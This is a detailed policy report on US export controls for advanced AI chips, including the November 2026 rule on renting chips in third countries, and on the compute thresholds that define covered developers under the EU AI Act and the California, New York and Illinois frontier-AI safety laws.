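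A separate rule normally covers foreign goods when US content makes up at least 25% of their value, or 10% for some sanctioned countries. In December 2024, the Bureau extended its authority to certain foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China if they contain even one US-origin chip, and told exporters to presume that all such machines do. In principle, this covers nearly every chipmaking machine in the world, but according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, some of the new controls had exemptions for companies from allied countries. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important foreign toolmakers, were exempt from the equipment rule, so the US still relied on their governments to restrict those companies' sales.

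Foundries often can't tell what a customer's chip is for. In late 2024, processors that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei's AI hardware. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any processor made with an advanced process, roughly 16 nanometres or newer, is a 3A090.a data-centre chip.

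The rule gave foundries three ways to overcome this presumption. The chip's designer could be approved by the Bureau or meet the criteria for an "authorised" designer. The foundry could package the chip itself and attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). Or a packaging company on the Bureau's approved list could attest to the same thing. The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries. A Chinese company that designs phone processors, for instance, can no longer rely on its chips' low transistor count.

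The change also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised because Israel is outside the eligible country groups. Designers there who don't already have the Bureau's approval face immediate disruption to orders for advanced data-centre chips.

### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau created ECCN 3A090 on 7 October 2022, along with controls on chipmaking equipment and limits on Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying that the US had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

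The 2022 test for chips depended partly on how fast they could exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in processing speed but had slower links, and legally sold them in China for about a year. In October 2023, the Bureau replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which ended those sales. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the Bureau extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers in China from getting chips through third countries.

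In December 2024, the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, issued new rules on chipmaking equipment, and added more than 140 entries to the Entity List. Until then, the chip controls had mainly covered processors.

The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), never took effect in practice. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and allocations that varied by country. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the Bureau did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear in the meantime which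 parts still applied, since some of them restated older guidance. When the Bureau rescinded the rule, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that its H20 chip would need a licence even though it was below the published limits. The Bureau can impose such a requirement by notifying a company directly. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supply commitments. In July, the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

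In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, while Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed them.

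Exporters must certify that there is enough supply for US customers, and sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its US sales, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also lists independent testing in the US and safeguards against remote use by unauthorised customers as conditions. Because the policy covers only exports from the US, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China.

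Nvidia, the largest supplier, got some licences but said in its November 2026 earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard in early December. It told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips to the region had brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Another supplier could still apply for a licence, because the Bureau's case-by-case policy remains in place.

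### The five countries and the Emirates

The November 2026 rule's new destination requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the four Asian countries regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what their economies' size would suggest. The article attributes this mostly to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, and suggests that some chips may also have gone on to China. This explanation does not cover Brazil, but the Bureau cites a high risk of diversion as its general reason for including all five countries.

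Reviewers consider the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how far it cooperates with the Bureau. A Malaysian cloud company with an excellent compliance record could therefore be denied a purchase because Malaysia's customs service is weak. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls, which gives governments a further reason to cooperate.

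The exemption for US-owned buyers applies only if the exporter reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The exemption gives US cloud companies a commercial advantage, because Amazon or Microsoft can keep building in Malaysia without waiting for licences while a local competitor has to apply. The reports also give the Bureau a running record of who is sending chips to these countries. The chips still need a licence if the US owner plans to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

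Sources differ on whether the November rule added a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight list the country as another destination with a new requirement, while the Bureau's own summary of the rule names only the five countries. A&O Shearman's account reconciles the two by explaining that the amended section mentions the Emirates, but only to the extent that a separate rule from July 2026 already required a licence.

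In that July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, a favoured category, and gave its government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips. Everyone else still needed a licence. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that part of this requirement was based on explanatory comments in the rule's preamble, not on an amendment to the regulations. The November rule appears to have written that part into the regulations, which would explain why it looked new. Unapproved buyers in the Emirates therefore needed a licence both before and after November.

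Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that the approved list in July included eight US companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 were approved for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

### Two bills before Congress

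All these policies are regulations, which an administration can change without Congress, as it did with the H20 and H200. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. Eastland reports that the bill would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. On that description, it would leave the H200 policy in place but prevent the government from extending it to the next generation of chips. The bill also has provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely using advanced chips located abroad.

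The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, particularly the exemptions for allied countries. After a period of negotiation with those allies, the administration would have to impose the controls directly on foreign companies. The main targets are ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned such companies from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but the latest one lets them do so with US permission. Because lithography machines need regular servicing, Washington could still slow down existing factories as well as new ones by withholding permission.

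By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders and Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include both bills in the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. The final text had not been published and Congress had not voted. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of passing. However, a similar chip bill, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

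### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers have fewer and worse chips than they would without them. Critics, including Nvidia and ASML, argue that the controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, which then improve faster. Both could be right, since a shortage can hold developers back now and help a domestic chip industry grow over time.

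Nvidia's past sales to China give a rough measure of the shortage. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power worldwide by the end of 2025. China used to account for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed at a fifth, Chinese companies would have bought about 2.6 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Instead, they had between 1.3 and 2.6 million from all suppliers, including legal purchases, domestic chips and smuggled ones.

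At the low end of that range, the controls deprived Chinese companies of at least half of the computing power they might have had, while at the high end smuggling and domestic production replaced nearly all of what was lost. Even then, scattered smuggled chips are hard to combine for one large training run. The estimate also leaves out rented chips and assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand, which is far from certain.

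The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute. This is a stronger admission than a general complaint about chips because it ties a particular weakness to a lack of compute. It doesn't prove that export controls were responsible, since DeepSeek also had less money than its largest American rivals.

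DeepSeek's earlier model V3 is the usual counterexample, but it is poor evidence about what happens when the controls work. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of the R1 reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China only because of the weakness in the 2022 rule. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model did show how much a skilled team could do with a modest cluster.

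The strongest evidence for faster substitution is Huawei's lead over Nvidia in China, which critics had predicted. But after the US eased its restrictions on the H20, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that large orders for the chip had not materialised, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. If Beijing steers buyers to domestic chips even when American ones are available, lifting the controls would not win back all the lost sales. Critics can reply that Beijing might not have done so without three years of restrictions, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the sales figures.

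Extra demand for Huawei's chips also helps only to the extent that Chinese factories can meet it, which depends more on the controls on equipment and memory than on those on finished chips. CXMT's growth in ordinary memory suggests that Chinese manufacturers can expand quickly when they can get the machines. They have not made similar progress in high-bandwidth memory and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where the controls are tightest. This supports the Match Act's premise that equipment controls hold back the substitution that chip controls encourage. It also fits a simpler explanation, that these are the hardest products in the industry to make and Chinese companies started late.

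## Renting computing power in another country

A company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. The chip stays in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while the customer sends programs and data and receives the results over the network. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could apparently rent any number of restricted chips this way without breaking US export rules.

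### Why the controls missed it

The gap in export controls on rented computing power came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's own advice. The Bureau said in a January 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the Bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The first controls on AI chips, introduced in 2022, applied to the hardware and not to the calculations that a remote customer ran on it.

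The October 2023 rule came closer to covering rentals because its headquarters test applied to chips going to or for a company from a restricted country (Macau or any country under a US arms embargo). But the rule did not expressly mention renting, and Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes its aim as stopping companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

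It is hard to tell how much computing power Chinese developers rented. National Law Review attributes the heavy chip imports of Malaysia and its neighbours mostly to such rentals, but import figures don't show who rented the chips, and Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese computing power excludes rented chips. Some chips may also have been moved after delivery. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

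Export licences give a better idea of how many chips individual developers wanted. Lau and colleagues cite records showing that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. These licences were for purchases, but developers that don't receive the chips they wanted to buy have an obvious reason to rent.

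### Earlier attempts to screen data centres and their customers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let data centre operators get approval in advance. A company from the US or certain allied countries could apply for a single approval to build in most of the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the company then had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the US and those allied countries. Operators from other countries, apart from those under an arms embargo, could seek approval for particular sites up to a set size. Both kinds of approval came with conditions on security and access. The Bureau abolished these approvals when it rescinded the rule, although a more general programme for trusted buyers remains.

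In May 2025, after deciding not to enforce the rule, the Bureau published guidance for chip sellers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that if a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, sellers were to treat this as a red flag, a warning sign they must resolve before going ahead. The Bureau was concerned that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller that found no sign of such uses could apparently still supply a data centre with Chinese customers.

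### What the November rule requires

According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule, which added section 744.24 to the export regulations on 19 November 2026, still controls the supply of hardware. For example, selling servers with H100s to a data centre in Japan does not require a licence because of the destination alone. But the manufacturer now needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' total processing performance scores) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country.

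The rule covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also covers any foreign-made server that contains a covered US chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company's subsidiary faces if it tries to buy Blackwell chips.

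Separate data centres count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. An operator can't avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka if the two sites work this way. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

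It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to different restricted companies, though a cautious operator would. WilmerHale describes the count as the access that restricted "companies" receive, which suggests that two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as computing power provided to "a" restricted company, which suggests that each customer is counted separately.

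Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the rule also applies when a customer uses rented chips to train or supply models for restricted companies. If a French software company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Shanghai bank, the seller may need a licence, even though the data centre has no direct Chinese customers.

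"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau expects the seller to obtain and keep records of how the data centre screens its customers, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). The screening must cover indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

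A seller that ships without a licence must also tell the data centre that it will need the Bureau's permission if it later starts providing restricted companies with computing power above the threshold. The Bureau treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips never move. Whoever has the hardware must get the permission, including an operator that played no part in importing it, and WilmerHale notes that US-owned operators abroad are not exempt.

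The rule has one exception, for computing power that a restricted company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content. The exporter must report the arrangement to the Bureau. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that systems with generative models don't qualify. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips in Japan to choose which shoes to show each shopper, but not to run a chatbot that answers questions about them. The same chips could do both jobs, so applying the exception requires good evidence of what the customer is running.

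Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports to them.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. As National Law Review reads it, the rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia or require customer checks there. American investigators can presumably reach an operator in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but this is still a large omission from a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese developers.

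### How much computing power the threshold allows

The H100's TPP is 15,824, so the threshold is equal to about 758 H100s:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758**

That is about 95 standard servers. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s would exceed it, as would five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, each with 72 of those chips.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to complete training runs of different sizes.

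| Training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek V3) | About 4 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU systemic-risk threshold) | Just over a year |
| 10^26 FLOP | Almost 11 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Over 100 years |

The limit is very strict for training a frontier model. Tencent's approved purchase of 150,000 chips was about 200 times what the threshold allows, if all were H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100.

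The limit restricts other work much less. In principle, these 758 chips could do the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, which took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, in half an hour. If one copy of a large model needs a few dozen chips, they could run about twenty copies. The rule is also more lenient than the controls on purchases, which require a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary to get a licence for even a single H100.

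The threshold measures capacity, and nothing in the law firms' accounts suggests that the length of the rental matters. A Chinese company would exceed it by renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 700 for five years. A developer might also rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily combine them for one training run, because linking the sites would make the chips count together, but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve users.

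The new threshold is low compared with earlier US policy. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence, though National Law Review cautions that this allowance applied to shipments, whereas the new threshold applies to access across linked sites. Under the May 2025 guidance, exporters were to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 H100 servers draw only about 1 megawatt. Renting them would cost roughly $11 million to $14 million a year, based on August 2025 contract prices and the 30% rise since, so even a medium-sized cloud contract can fall under the rule.

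### The burden on operators in allied countries

Katten warns that the rule may affect anyone who owns, operates or finances a data centre outside the US, or supplies hardware to one, even in an allied country. A Japanese operator with no Chinese customers still has to show its American supplier how it screens customers. It may also have to ask its customers what they do for their own clients, which they may regard as confidential. The operator's easiest response is to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including companies the rule would allow it to serve.

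However, the rule does not ban sales to such data centres, and operators can serve smaller Chinese customers without a licence. Large cloud companies that do little business with China can probably absorb the cost of extra checks. Southeast Asian operators that built their businesses on Chinese demand have much more to lose, but they are the companies the Bureau meant to target.

Host governments may collect some of the necessary information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help identify large sites, but not the companies renting them.

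### Were the old deals legal?

The Bureau also maintains that some rentals were already illegal. It says that since 2023 an existing control, section 744.23, has applied whenever a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning the company uses more than half of the total computing power. In the Bureau's view, companies that broke this rule should report themselves.

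The two tests can give opposite results, as these examples for data centres with a single Chinese customer show.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese customer | Above the 2026 threshold? | Above the 50% test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's statements about earlier deals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them. The 2009 advice was widely known. The May 2025 guidance treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military or weapons uses, which would have been strange if the Bureau already thought many of these deals were illegal. Even supporters of the new rule have described renting as a loophole. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee,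 welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

The Bureau's position is more plausible for a data centre that an operator built for a single Chinese tenant. Buying chips solely for that tenant's use is close to buying them "for" a Chinese company, which the 2023 rule restricted. The argument is much weaker for a cloud company whose Chinese customers gradually grew to 51% of its business. Either kind of operator now takes a risk if it applies for a licence to continue, because it could have to describe an arrangement that the Bureau considers a past violation.

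### Does the Bureau have the authority?

The Bureau's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that the act authorizes every part of the new rule, because the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, as well as the export of chips. The Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the 2018 act to cloud access. That bill attracted some support from both parties but has not become law. The Bureau's request suggests that it thought it needed new powers, though agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

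The Bureau defends the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. Export law already lets it require a licence based on how a buyer plans to use a product. This makes its case fairly strong for new shipments, since the manufacturer in the earlier example is still exporting servers to Japan. The case is weaker for chips already abroad, where the only change is who logs in. For existing rentals, WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

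Congress could settle part of the dispute through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package. Lau and colleagues report that in an updated version, the ban on selling China the most advanced chips has no end date and also covers using them remotely. In early December, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had changed little. If the final ban covers only Blackwell-class chips, any limits on renting H100s and H200s would still depend on the Bureau's disputed authority.

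The November rule remains in force in the meantime. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be among the main issues. Operators with Chinese customers face their own deadline four weeks later, and may not know by then whether the rule will change on either point.

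## Which developers the safety laws cover

The November rule on renting limits how much hardware a customer can use at one time. The safety laws instead count the total computation that went into a model, whether the developer bought its chips, rented them or got them illegally.

The American threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, which no publicly known model then had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same threshold into law that September, and New York and Illinois copied California. The EU had already chosen a threshold ten times lower.

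| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services |
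| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | State authorities |

### The three state laws

California's law applies to "frontier developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* defines as companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold. The word "initiated" means the law also covers a developer whose first large training run is still in progress. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that all frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue is included, so Alphabet's revenue counts toward Google DeepMind's total.

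New York's original RAISE Act applied its main duties to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, and it exempted universities doing academic research, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York may still diverge from California in the details, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

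Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that, unlike California's and New York's, requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because no major developer will keep its models out of all three states. The laws also apply to foreign companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads them as covering anyone whose models are accessible to users in any of the three states.

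The switch from spending to revenue matters most for well-funded start-ups with little revenue. Renting the 29,000 H100s for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $120 million to $145 million at recent prices. A company could raise that much before selling anything. New York's original test would have classed it as a large developer after one such run. Under the amended law, the company has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

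### The European test

The EU AI Act has two levels, the lower of which covers general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because its task is too narrow.

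The upper level covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines these as models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Developers of smaller models are exempt from some duties if they release the model free of charge under an open-source licence, but developers of models with systemic risk still have all of theirs.

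A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. This can be months before the model exists. Developers have to reserve chips well ahead of a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start, and to notify if the estimate is above 10^25. If the estimate is lower, they must keep tracking the total during training. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the provider arrived at it.

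When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. It must supply the evidence, such as test results or forecasts based on smaller models, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission considers what the model can do without safeguards, so promising good ones doesn't help. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

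This route should get easier for smaller models, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. If frontier training runs now use around 10^27 FLOP, a new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used about 1% as much compute, and its provider could plausibly show that it isn't among the most advanced.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include much more than compute. For models that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months.

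These EU duties apply only if the model reaches the EU market, including as part of a chatbot or phone app. If a developer in another country clearly rules out any use in the EU, but a German software company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission would treat the German company as the provider, with whatever duties the model brings. The state laws depend less on release. The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it also applies to a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

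The guidelines don't bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. But the guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so the Commission will probably challenge a provider that departs from them.

### What adds to a model's total

The general rule, that developers count whatever compute contributed to a model's capabilities, leaves several practical cases to settle.

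Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, counts in full toward the compute threshold. This includes fine-tuning after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could release a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, use another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, and pass the 10^25 threshold for notifying the Commission months after customers started using the model.

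In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The Commission has no separate rule for this, but it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data even if the data is discarded, so developers should presumably count the compute used for failed attempts as well as successful ones. For language models that learn from long chains of reasoning, generating the attempts can take more compute than updating the model afterward.

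If a developer merges two existing models, the compute for both counts toward the total. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if anyone can download the data, since a developer often can't tell it from other public text. Calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory don't count either. These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower, general-purpose threshold, developers count only the compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters.

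The state definitions are much shorter than the Commission's. New York's counts integer as well as floating-point operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Like California's, it counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Neither state lists exclusions as the Commission does, so a developer just under 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data it discarded.

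### When a company changes someone else's model

Many companies start from an open model that another developer trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly, which as a rule of thumb means the changes used more than a third as much compute as the original training did.

For an open model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of the training compute is 10^25 FLOP. To pass that in a hundred days, a company modifying the model would need about 2,900 H100s, which would cost roughly $12 million to $14 million to rent. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. The preference tuning of Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 20,000 times less than 10^25.

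If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because the original is a systemic-risk model.

| Compute the company adds | If it knows the original figure | If it can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
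| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Provider of a systemic-risk model |

A company in the middle row has good reason to choose a model whose developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, because the company can calculate the training compute from those two numbers.

A company that does become a provider has to notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks, but its technical documentation and summary of training data need to cover only what it changed.

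The same company would be outside the state laws in every row, because the original run and the largest addition total 4.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half the American threshold of 10^26. Someone who lightly fine-tunes a model already above that threshold should also be outside them, since California's definition of a frontier developer requires the company itself to have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

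The European Commission says that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as forward-looking. It justifies a relative limit by noting that larger models need more compute to learn the same amount of new data. That is correct, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the limit. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should anticipate such small changes in its own risk assessment, which is hard once anyone can download the model.

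The rules also leave a gap for models just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is above 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so neither company would meet the usual criteria. The Commission would have to show that the change was significant for some other reason.

### How many models and companies are above the thresholds

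Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP covers releases only up to mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that 33 models from twelve developers are above that threshold, and it lists another 22 that are probably below it but might not be.

| Developer | Home | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest with an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 |
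| Anthropic | US | 5 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| xAI | US | 2 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | US | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 |
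| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 |

Many of these figures are guesses. Where a developer gave too little information, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, using models of known size to see how much compute usually goes with a given score. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. The models near the threshold could therefore be on either side of it.

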